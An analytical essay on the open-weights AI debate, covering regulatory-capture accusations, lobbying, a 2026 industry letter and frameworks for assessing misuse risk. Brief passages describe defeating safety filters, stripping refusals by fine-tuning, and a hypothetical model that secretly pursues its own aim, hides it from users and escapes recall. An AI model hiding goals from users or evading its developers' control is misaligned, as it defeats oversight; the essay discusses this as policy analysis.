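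Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that outsiders can attack an open model in any way they like, check it for bias and publish the results, whereas with a closed model they often have to take the company's word. But without the training data, they may be unable to explain what they find. For instance, a model's frequent use of the word "delve" may come from formal Nigerian English in that data, but outsiders can't confirm this.

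Openness helps people find a model's faults more than it helps them fix them. A volunteer who finds a bug in open software can write and submit a fix. According to Nobel and colleagues, nobody can confidently do this for a model trained on secret data. If the original developer issues a correction, it does not automatically reach old copies.

Discovery is still valuable, and it can benefit closed models too. Surman mentioned researchers who had used open models to develop a way of testing chatbots' safety filters and found that it worked on popular closed products. The method tests a filter by defeating it, so it is also useful to attackers, but the companies could not have strengthened their filters against an attack they did not know about.

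Access for researchers was a second benefit. Casado argued that without open models, academics would be shut out of the field because they can seldom afford to train a large language model themselves. Howard noted that OpenAI and Anthropic justified building powerful models by saying that nobody could study the risks properly without them, and he thought the same reasoning applied to everyone else. Giving weights only to vetted researchers would meet part of this need, but when Meta tried that with LLaMA, the weights leaked after about a week.

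Thirty economists, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, argued in Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* that open models would make it easier for new companies to enter the market and let non-profit organisations build tools for which they could not afford a closed model. The economists were more careful than Casado about safety. They thought openness generally helped people make reliable products and check them, but acknowledged "vigorous debate" on the central question of whether wider access would help malicious users.

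Supporters of open models also wanted to avoid depending on a handful of suppliers. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that if thousands of applications used one company's model, a single weakness would expose all of them. Employers who used the same model to screen applicants might all reject the same person. A few companies would also decide what chatbots could say and could influence the opinions of a great many people. A choice of open models would reduce these risks only if people chose different ones, because thousands of applications built on Llama would also share its weaknesses.

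### Who can afford to use an open model?

Some who distrusted the large companies doubted that open models would weaken them. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, agreed that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and extend them. But they found that very few organisations, almost all corporations, had the resources to build AI from scratch or run large systems for many users. They argued that openness alone did not secure democratic access to AI or meaningful competition, or solve the problem of oversight. They added that some companies used the language of openness to resist regulation, and profited from the unpaid work of open-source contributors while setting the standards that others followed.

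A person with the weights of a very large model but no data centre has nothing like "the full power of AI". This is a serious difficulty for Howard, who asked what would happen if everyone got that power. The lack of a data centre matters less to a hospital that wants to run a modest model on its own machines. Downloading the weights gives the hospital real independence, but it still relies on somebody else to train the next version. Nobel and colleagues observed that an outsider could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data. When Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026, people who had built on Llama could keep what they had but could not produce its successor themselves.

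The same dependence makes open weights somewhat less frightening. In 2016, the Astral Codex Ten author opposed OpenAI's original plan to share its work openly, because it seemed then that a leaked algorithm might let anyone become a leading AI laboratory. But leading laboratories turned out to need enormous computing power as well. Someone who downloads a model today can run it and fine-tune it for good or bad purposes, but usually can't afford to train a much stronger one.

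## Did large companies use the fear of extinction against open-source rivals?

A company that sells access to a closed model loses business when its customers can download a free model that is nearly as good. In 2023 several critics accused such companies of spreading fear of extinction to get laws passed against open models. Some large companies asked for rules that would have benefited them. There is much less evidence that they invented the fear, or that they wanted the rules mainly to hurt open-source developers.

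### Ng, Hinton and LeCun

The accusation became a public quarrel at the end of October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and once taught Sam Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists had used this fear as a weapon to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) pointed out that he didn't name any company.

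In remarks quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), Ng said that two bad ideas, that AI could wipe out humanity and that governments should impose burdensome licensing, had combined to produce the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI. He favoured thoughtful regulation but expected licensing to crush innovation.

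Geoffrey Hinton replied on X that Ng was alleging a conspiracy by big technology companies, and he cited his own resignation as evidence against it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere. If Google had wanted to frighten the public about extinction, Hinton probably would not have felt that he had to resign before speaking about it. But Ng had accused companies and lobbyists, not every scientist who was afraid, and Hinton's resignation is not evidence of what Altman believed or what any company's lobbyists were asking for.

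Yann LeCun sided with Ng but made a weaker claim. He told Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research, open-source code and open models. His claim allowed that Hinton was honest, even if the people he was helping were not. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, so he was also defending his employer's strategy.

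Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" with no basis in scientific evidence, and said big technology companies were using it to promote their products and strengthen their position. Elon Musk, who had his own AI company by then, replied to Ng that the danger came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage", which is roughly the reasoning behind a compute threshold.

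### Baptists and bootleggers

LeCun's claim resembles a theory that Marc Andreessen had been promoting since June. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrowed from economics the idea that "Baptists and bootleggers" often support the same rule. The phrase refers to the campaign to ban alcohol in the United States. Baptists wanted a ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining the country. Bootleggers stood to get rich by selling liquor illegally once nobody could buy it lawfully, and they did not have to persuade the public because the Baptists were already doing so.

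In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and the bootleggers are companies that want to keep out competitors. He explained this on a podcast in July, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023). He said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers and former officials. He thought they were lobbying for protection against open source as well as start-ups, and that some policymakers in Washington were trying to work out how to ban open-source AI. When Fortune asked his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which big companies he meant, a spokesperson declined to give examples.

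Andreessen's main precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis so that no bank would be too big to fail. He said that lawyers and lobbyists wrote much of it, and that the same enormous banks dominated Wall Street afterwards. Confino agreed that they still did. But those banks were already enormous before the law, so their survival does not show that the law protected them.

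The theory explains how a rule that serves private interests can win wide support without a conspiracy. It is harder to use the theory to accuse a company, because almost any rule benefits some company, and benefiting from a rule does not show that the company was behind it. The theory also does not help decide whether the Baptists are right, since bootleggers would have profited from Prohibition whether or not alcohol was harmful.

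The theory also applies to Andreessen's own side. Volunteers who love open software and firms that profit from free models oppose the same regulations. Andreessen sat on Meta's board and ran a16z, which invested in technology start-ups. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* describes the advocates of regulation as a mixture of idealists and opportunists, and gives this as the reason the firm built its own political programme.

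Ng, LeCun and Andreessen made claims that need different kinds of evidence. Someone who says that the warnings were insincere has to show what the people giving them privately believed. Someone who says that companies exploited other people's sincere fear has to show what the companies asked for, and that they used the fear to get it. Someone who says that licensing would favour established companies, whatever anyone intended, only has to show that the rules would have that effect.

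### Did the people who gave the warnings believe them?

Ng offered no private email or former colleague's account to show that executives doubted their public statements. Companies could have amplified the fear of extinction in 2023, but they probably did not create it. Newspapers had been quoting such warnings for years, and AI Impacts had found the same worry among machine-learning researchers before ChatGPT came out.

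The academics who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement had less to gain from it than the executives, though some had ties to the industry. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), based on an investigation by the campaigning non-profit The Citizens, noted that Google had given money to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The grants it listed began in 2016 and total $10 million. Such grants give a researcher some reason not to offend the donor, but it is hard to see why they would lead him to warn that the donor's products might cause human extinction.

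Executives' motives are harder to judge because they were also selling a product. Altman may have sincerely believed both that advanced AI could end humanity and that a careful company like his own ought to build it first. The second belief served his interests, which may have made it easier to believe. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it he would still have believed in a different job.

The critics don't need to prove that the executives are insincere, since a company can profit from a fear that its chief executive genuinely holds. Unfortunately, Ng made the executives' sincerity the issue in his accusation, so Hinton could answer it by pointing to his own.

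### Did companies exploit the fear?

Altman gave the critics their strongest evidence. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. OpenAI had the most capable model on the market, so anyone trying to catch up with it would have needed a license from that agency.

In June 2023 TIME published documents about OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had been asking European officials for lighter rules while Altman toured the world calling for stronger ones. The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which attaches strict duties to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In June 2022 OpenAI's staff told the European Commission they were worried that general-purpose systems might be put in that class. In September 2022 the company sent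 officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system.

The paper also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain that amendment and gave the makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had commented at policymakers' request and supported the aim of safe AI.

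Two specialists who read the paper for TIME criticized OpenAI. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, thought the company was hiding a financial interest behind talk of public benefit. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum.

The documents are good evidence that OpenAI disliked rules that would burden its existing products, but weak evidence for what Ng alleged. OpenAI sent its paper before ChatGPT came out and eight months before the statement on extinction, so it was not exploiting the alarm of 2023. OpenAI also asked for fewer duties on general-purpose models, whereas a company trying to regulate its smaller rivals out of business would have wanted more. Microsoft and Google had argued in Brussels that the strictest duties should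 fall on companies that apply a model to a risky purpose rather than on those that build it. Ng and Jeremy Howard recommended much the same thing in defence of open source.

OpenAI's positions in Brussels and Washington are compatible if Altman thought that the models of 2022 were fairly safe but later ones might not be. They are also compatible if he simply preferred rules that would apply to other companies and not OpenAI, or that would not apply to anyone for a few years. We cannot tell from the lobbying alone which explanation is right.

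The exemptions in the licensing proposals are also consistent with both sincere fear of powerful models and fear of competition from them, since either would put the threshold in about the same place. OpenAI had asked governments to exempt projects below a high capability threshold, which would have exempted every open model of the time. A company trying to destroy open source would be unlikely to ask for that. But the exemption posed little risk to OpenAI's business, because a model too weak to need a licence was probably also too weak to take its best customers, and the licence requirement would start to matter just as an open model caught up.

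Ng also weakened his own case a few weeks later by saying that officials rolled their eyes at the idea of extinction. If he was right, the fear of extinction can't have helped lobbyists much in Washington.

### Would the rules have favoured large companies anyway?

Tests, audits and lawyers cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they take up a larger share of the small company's budget. This is the easiest part of the criticism to defend, and even Anderljung and colleagues conceded it.

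How much this matters depends on the threshold above which developers need a licence. If complying with a licensing law cost $4 million, that would add only 1 per cent to the roughly $400 million that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost at early 2024 prices. But it would be more than four times what Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan thought Falcon's developers had spent on computation. A high threshold applies to organisations that can afford to comply, but lowering it could shut out most of the others.

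A bigger problem than paperwork for an open developer, though, is that it cannot control a model after release, whatever its budget. Under rules that demand such control, a small start-up with a closed model might do better than Meta. So these rules are more accurately described as favouring closed companies than as favouring large ones.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI, repeatedly accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic used fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow. In August 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the regulations Anthropic had supported exempted firms with low revenue or modest spending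 on training, or applied only to the most advanced models.

Exemptions like these address the cost of compliance, but they don't help a developer that publishes a model as capable as Anthropic's own, the competitor Anthropic has most reason to worry about. Sacks replied that a government agency for AI would leave models waiting in long queues for approval while China went ahead without that constraint. He wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize".

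Amodei attributed AI's concentration of power mainly to the computing resources needed to build the best models, and little to regulation. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he said that open models merely shifted power to whoever had the most chips. He wanted rules that would constrain the leading companies and still leave room for open weights. He also supported a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate their own industry, though this is unlikely to reassure people worried about regulatory capture.

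Kahn thought the argument set up a false choice between regulation and competition. Big restaurant chains probably find it easier than family businesses to comply with food safety laws, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the laws. Restaurants are much cheaper to start than AI laboratories, so the comparison somewhat understates how much regulation could harm competition in AI. But he was right that a rule can help large firms and still be worth having.

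### Who paid for influence?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying for AI fellows to work in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. More than a dozen fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such staff.

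The Horizon Institute is a non-profit that places fellows in government. Critics feared that its fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because the AI industry was placing people in Congress who might write the laws governing it. Horizon replied that its programme did not pursue particular policies and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

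The fellows very likely made some difference, since a senator with few technical staff will rely on whoever is in the office, but it is unclear what they changed. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing that September, but their June letter to Meta had been about misuse, not extinction.

Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. Most of Open Philanthropy's funding seems to belong with the Baptists, since the foundation funded work on AI risk because it took the risk seriously. But its links with OpenAI and Anthropic make the two groups hard to separate. A former OpenAI employee in Blumenthal's office, for example, could have been a sincere believer, a friend of the company or both.

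Technology companies spent far more on ordinary lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro, 5 per cent more than the year before. The salaries of a dozen or so fellows can only have been a small fraction of that. But the $69 million covered every subject the companies cared about, from taxes to privacy, and the five disagreed about open models, which Meta's share may have helped to defend.

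Similar questions arose in Britain, where Byline Times listed the connections of people on the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of its advisory board, had co-founded an investment company that raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was also advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a home with its executive director when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The researcher David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism. The government department responsible said its usual conflict-of-interest rules applied, but didn't explain to The Citizens what that meant in practice.

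The article is openly hostile to effective altruism, and it treats a research grant and a stake in a company as much the same problem. Still, a reader would want to know about most of these links. They show that the government drew its advisers from a small circle of people who knew, employed and funded one another, but not that any adviser recommended restricting open models or did so to benefit a company.

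Rishi Sunak's later career prompted similar suspicion. In 2025, 14 months after leaving office as prime minister, he arranged to become a paid adviser to Anthropic, with the fee going to a charity he and his wife had founded. ACOBA, the committee that examined former ministers' jobs, reviewed the role. Its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that he had met the company once, at a round table in May 2023, and had made no decisions specific to it. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. However, it accepted that some of his policies could look beneficial to a company like Anthropic, and it barred him from lobbying the government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left office.

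By 2025, opponents of AI regulation were spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. According to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*, federal filings show that one of the network's committees spent more than $4.4 million against him. The advertisements attacked Bores over immigration enforcement because he had once worked for the data company Palantir, although one of Palantir's founders helped fund the network. The article also cites an online analysis claiming that the network meant to make an example of Bores, but this is weaker evidence than the filings.

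OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded the same campaign against AI regulation as Andreessen's firm. This does not fit easily with Andreessen's theory, because if closed laboratories were the bootleggers, Brockman should have been funding support for regulation. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he also gave $26 million to a committee supporting President Trump. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. The two companies, or at least their leaders, took different sides despite having much the same commercial interest in keeping their weights private.

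### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the companies had a much stronger commercial reason to oppose open models than in 2023. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones on some tests and cost far less to use. American businesses were already turning to Chinese models, and officials in the Trump administration were considering restrictions. If OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to get rid of open competitors, they had a good opportunity to try.

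Some executives' statements sounded as if they did. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that a world dominated by open models might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good. He also said that nobody could pay for the next generation of models if most people used free ones. Sacks read this as an admission that the strategy was regulatory capture. Ball later said he had not been urging the government to discourage Chinese AI, and both he and OpenAI said his comments were not the company's official position.

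On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter defending open weights, signed by Meta, Microsoft and others. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 signatory organisations, including Andreessen Horowitz, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and EleutherAI. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued against prohibiting them. They said that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous. The letter does not mention the Chinese models that had provoked the dispute.

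Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but added their names over the following weekend. Anthropic never signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Anthropic's absence led Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety to defend its business model.

The companies that signed also stood to gain commercially from the policy they supported, though that policy was to keep open models free of restrictions. Forlini did not believe that either side was acting purely on principle. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and its biggest customers among the closed laboratories were trying to design their own chips. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, would welcome lower prices. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* added that Microsoft and Google sell access to open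 models through their own services, and that many of the signatories wanted to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Forlini suggested that even OpenAI had a selfish reason to sign, because it feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. A few weeks earlier, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's closed models off the market over security concerns. An official who can ban a rival's open model may use the same power on a closed one, so a closed company cannot be sure that regulation will benefit it.

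The most damaging claim against the closed companies is a New York Times report, as described by The Decoder, that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. If the report is right, OpenAI was doing so while its name was on a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. A company could hold both positions if it wanted American developers to publish weights freely and Chinese models kept out. But OpenAI's signature did not prove that it welcomed open competition.

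Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He admitted that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. He also argued that a ban would not address his two main worries. The first was that authoritarian governments would use AI to gain permanent military superiority, which they could do with models they never published. The second was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. He considered open models potentially riskier on this second point, but did not expect legitimate American businesses to cause such harm.

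He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He rejected the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to put in place.

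Amodei's denial and the newspaper's report could both be true. He denied wanting to ban open-weight models as a category, and the report was about restrictions on Chinese ones. The controls he favored on chips and distillation would make it harder for Moonshot to produce its next model, whether or not it published the weights. They would also ease the pressure on Anthropic's prices. He had held similar views for some time, so he did not invent them for the occasion, but his policy could be sincere and still benefit Anthropic financially.

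The episode makes one part of Ng's accusation look less plausible. The companies were under more pressure from open models than ever before, yet the public arguments were mostly about China, cyberattacks, biological weapons and who would pay for future research. Amodei's remark about alignment was the closest anyone in the exchange came to mentioning extinction. National security was a more persuasive argument in Washington. The episode can't show what the same companies were doing three years earlier, when the leading open models were well behind GPT-4 and took much less business from OpenAI.

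Compulsory testing would indicate Amodei's motives more clearly than anything he has written about them. He said that tests should show whether open models are more dangerous, and that this should not be "decided in advance". If a cheap open model as good as Anthropic's passed such tests, he would have to choose between that principle and his company's revenue.

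## Why might open weights carry risks that closed models do not?

Even if some companies had selfish reasons for warning about open models, the warnings could still be correct. In a 2023 paper, Seger and colleagues made one of the fullest cases for them. Their argument rests on four things a developer can't do after publishing a model's weights: take the model back, see how people use it, keep its safeguards in place, and make sure corrections reach every copy. The paper shares three authors with the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, but its argument about open weights doesn't depend on licensing or on an AI system escaping human control.

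### What the developer can no longer do

Developers cannot take back open weights once they release them, so they cannot undo a mistaken decision to release. Testing beforehand catches some problems, but people sometimes discover what a model can do many months after it comes out.

The developer also can't watch what people do with downloaded copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer can't trace abuse to its source, which makes harm hard to remedy as well as prevent. A company can label everything its service produces as AI-generated, but someone running their own copy can leave the label out.

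Fine-tuning can strip a model's refusals at low cost. Seger and colleagues concluded that nobody can assume a model will behave safely after release just because it did so in tests behind a company's filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to consider what it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Teaching a model a new dangerous skill is harder than removing its refusals, because it takes suitable data and some expertise. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

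Thousands of products may inherit the same flaw from one open model, and a corrected version helps only those whose makers install it. Many users neglect ordinary software updates, even though these usually make a program work better. Seger and colleagues pointed out that AI safety updates often stop a model from doing something, so someone who uses an image generator to make nude art or commit fraud has a reason to keep the old version.

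Misuse by people is enough to make open weights worrying. Seger and colleagues had in mind disasters such as an attack that kills tens of thousands of people, which is still far from extinction. Training the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta millions of dollars, but Seger and colleagues estimated that anyone could rent the processors to run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker looking for one weakness in a power grid might need only a few good answers. The largest open models of 2026 take more computing power to run, and Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from people with substantial resources. That reduces the number of potential attackers but leaves the most capable ones.

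### What the alternatives give up

Seger and colleagues thought that a model too dangerous to publish now might become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved. They recommended sharing it in other ways in the meantime.

In a staged release, a company offers successively larger versions of a model through its own service and watches how people use each one. If it has to add many safeguards between stages, open release would probably lead to abuse, since users could remove those safeguards. Staged release delays useful applications, and competitors that skip the stages may take the company's customers unless a regulator makes everyone follow the same procedure. It might also miss patient criminals who behave well while the company is watching.

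A developer can also limit access to people it has vetted. It can let them download the weights, but the leak of LLaMA showed that this restriction may not last long. Or it can keep the weights and offer researchers a special service that gives them more freedom than ordinary customers have. That would be enough for many safety tests, but researchers who study how a model's internal numbers produce its answers need full or nearly full access. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that limiting this research would be a small loss because its methods did not yet work on the largest models, but that reason weakens as the methods improve.

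Vetting also gives the company power over its critics. It might favour friendly researchers, or allow good independent work only on questions that don't embarrass it. Seger and colleagues suggested that a body representing several interests could decide who gets access, and that developers could give weights to businesses after checking their identity and plans. Some of the best work on open models comes from people who did not need permission, and an anonymous volunteer could not pass such a check, though a hospital probably could.

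Companies can also pay the public to report faults. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, offering prizes worth $20,000 in total, and received more than 1,500 submissions, but few revealed problems its own testers had missed.

A developer that still wants to publish a model's weights can try to leave out the dangerous ability. After users got around the filter on the first version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI began removing inappropriate images from the training data of later versions. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to spend heavily on such work. He argues that if it abandoned open models, Chinese ones would spread anyway and might be less safe. Leaving out dangerous abilities keeps most of the benefits of openness but also removes some useful knowledge. A model that knows nothing about viruses, for example, is less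 help to a doctor. The approach may also fail if someone fine-tunes the missing knowledge back in. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described technical solutions for open models as still emerging and often reducing the benefits of openness.

### A system nobody could switch off

People who fear extinction also argue that a developer cannot recall an open model if it proves dangerous. Suppose a developer discovers, a year after release, that its model, when left to work for a long time, sometimes pursues an aim of its own and hides this from its users. If the model is closed, the company can shut down every copy unless one has already escaped its computers. It has no such control over copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. Some of them would delete their copies at once, but others would not hear the news or would not believe it, and a few might keep running the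 model out of curiosity.

Seger and colleagues considered loss of control more speculative than misuse. Tse and colleagues left it out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though they promised to add it if the evidence changed. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open models and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The other, Concordia AI, works on preventing catastrophes.

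Nobody could recall a model after its weights were released, but there is no evidence that anyone will need to, and such evidence may not appear until a dangerous model does. A runaway copy of a very large model would probably need a data centre, which the authorities could find and disconnect. That would be less reassuring if developers later fit the same abilities into a model that runs on a laptop.

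Supporters of openness add that the fault might not have gone unnoticed for a year if outsiders could have studied the weights. Eiras and colleagues saw a real disadvantage in being unable to withdraw an open model or force its users to update it, but still favoured publishing even much more advanced systems, partly because they expected this to help alignment research. Their argument is strongest if outsiders find the fault before release, because finding it later helps only the owners who are willing to act on it. Vetted access would also allow outsiders to find it before release.

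### Marginal risk in six steps

These arguments describe how open weights could make harm easier, but they do not establish how much harm would happen without open weights. Kapoor and colleagues designed a six-step framework to assess this for intentional misuse. One of their examples was using AI to search software for security flaws automatically.

The first step in assessing the risk of open weights is to identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In cybersecurity, an individual hacker, a small group or a state might use a model to find software flaws to exploit. The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Hackers had also used automated search tools for years.

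The third step covers existing defences, again without open models. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software and fix what they find, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect a system in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.

The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded in automating the search for security flaws with an open model. Criminals advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. It was also unclear whether closed models were much safer. A company can see that a customer is looking for security flaws but may be unable to tell whether the customer is an attacker or the owner of the software. When the researchers showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a known flaw, both models found the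 flaw.

The fifth step is to assess how easily society could develop new defences. Other researchers had already used language models to help a popular flaw-finding tool examine more code, and Google was using them to explain how malicious programs worked. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk to be low.

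The last step is to state the assumptions behind that judgement. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Stating the last assumption is useful because anyone worried about future models will probably dispute it.

The framework does not always favour open models. Its creators also applied it to fake sexual images and found that open models had added considerably to the risk, even though people had made such images with Photoshop and simpler AI tools long before Stable Diffusion. Someone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, then share it with people who had no technical skill. The models also ran on ordinary laptops, so it was too late to stop their spread. It was more realistic to act against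 the specially adapted versions and the distribution of the images.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse they had identified, and found six incomplete. The exception was Thiel and colleagues' study of child sexual abuse material. It found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the material on the forums it examined, traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, and explained how a flood of them would hinder investigators looking for real children. It also discussed the weaknesses of possible defences.

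Kapoor and colleagues scored the paper by Seger and colleagues only on cyberattacks, and it scored poorly. It described the threat of malicious software in broad terms, without saying who would make it or how common such attacks already were. It gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any attacks, and did not compare open models with closed ones or with information on the internet. The study of biological weapons risk by Gopal and colleagues also made no comparison with the internet. Some of Seger's co-authors had also worked on the studies of targeted phishing and voice cloning, so the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues assessed were not fully independent of one another.

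Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. This caveat applies especially to Seger and colleagues, who wrote mainly about models that did not yet exist and so could not have caused any incidents. But given the low scores, people who cited these studies in early 2024 as proof that open models had made the world more dangerous were usually claiming too much.

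### Does the comparison miss future dangers?

Even if an open model adds little risk today, a much stronger one may add more. Kapoor and colleagues anticipated this. In the sixth step of their framework, they ask for forecasts of how capabilities and costs will change, and they expected researchers to repeat the analysis as models improved. Repeating it can inform decisions about the next model, but developers can't recall weights they have already released. A released model may also become more dangerous later, for instance if someone invents a tool that makes it more useful to attackers. Tse and colleagues therefore want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities. Kapoor and colleagues also admitted that their framework can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of, and that it does not weigh risks against benefits.

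In its July 2026 letter, whose signatories Microsoft lists, the technology industry asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for most kinds of fraud, where society can learn from early cases and adjust, but it would be a poor rule for pandemics because the first demonstrated harm would already be a disaster. Researchers can sometimes gather evidence before any harm occurs by comparing how well people perform a task with and without a model, in what the *International AI Safety Report* calls uplift studies. If a government refused to require even this kind of evidence, it could ban almost any model because of a frightening story.

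The same report describes a subtler problem, which critics call the "boiling frog". If developers compare each new release with what is already available, including earlier open models, every release raises the baseline level of risk for the next one. Suppose that ten releases in a row each increase the risk of some disaster by 10 per cent. No single increase looks alarming, but by the end the risk is about 2.6 times as high as at the start.

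When OpenAI assessed its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, it could compare the model with open models already available. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), those from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already performed about as well on a test of practical biological knowledge. On that measure, one more open model added little, even if all of them together had added a great deal.

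Defenders of the framework can reply that earlier open releases should not count as part of the background, because the framework's second and third steps describe the risks and defences without any open models. Kapoor and colleagues also allowed other comparisons, such as with releasing the same model only through a company's service, provided the analyst checks how well the company's safeguards work.

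They can also point out that the baseline sometimes does rise. Once a dangerous model is public, withholding an equally capable one protects hardly anybody. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar point about fake sexual images, noting that people would go on misusing the old models even if new ones had perfect safeguards. It would be odd to punish a developer for what earlier developers had done.

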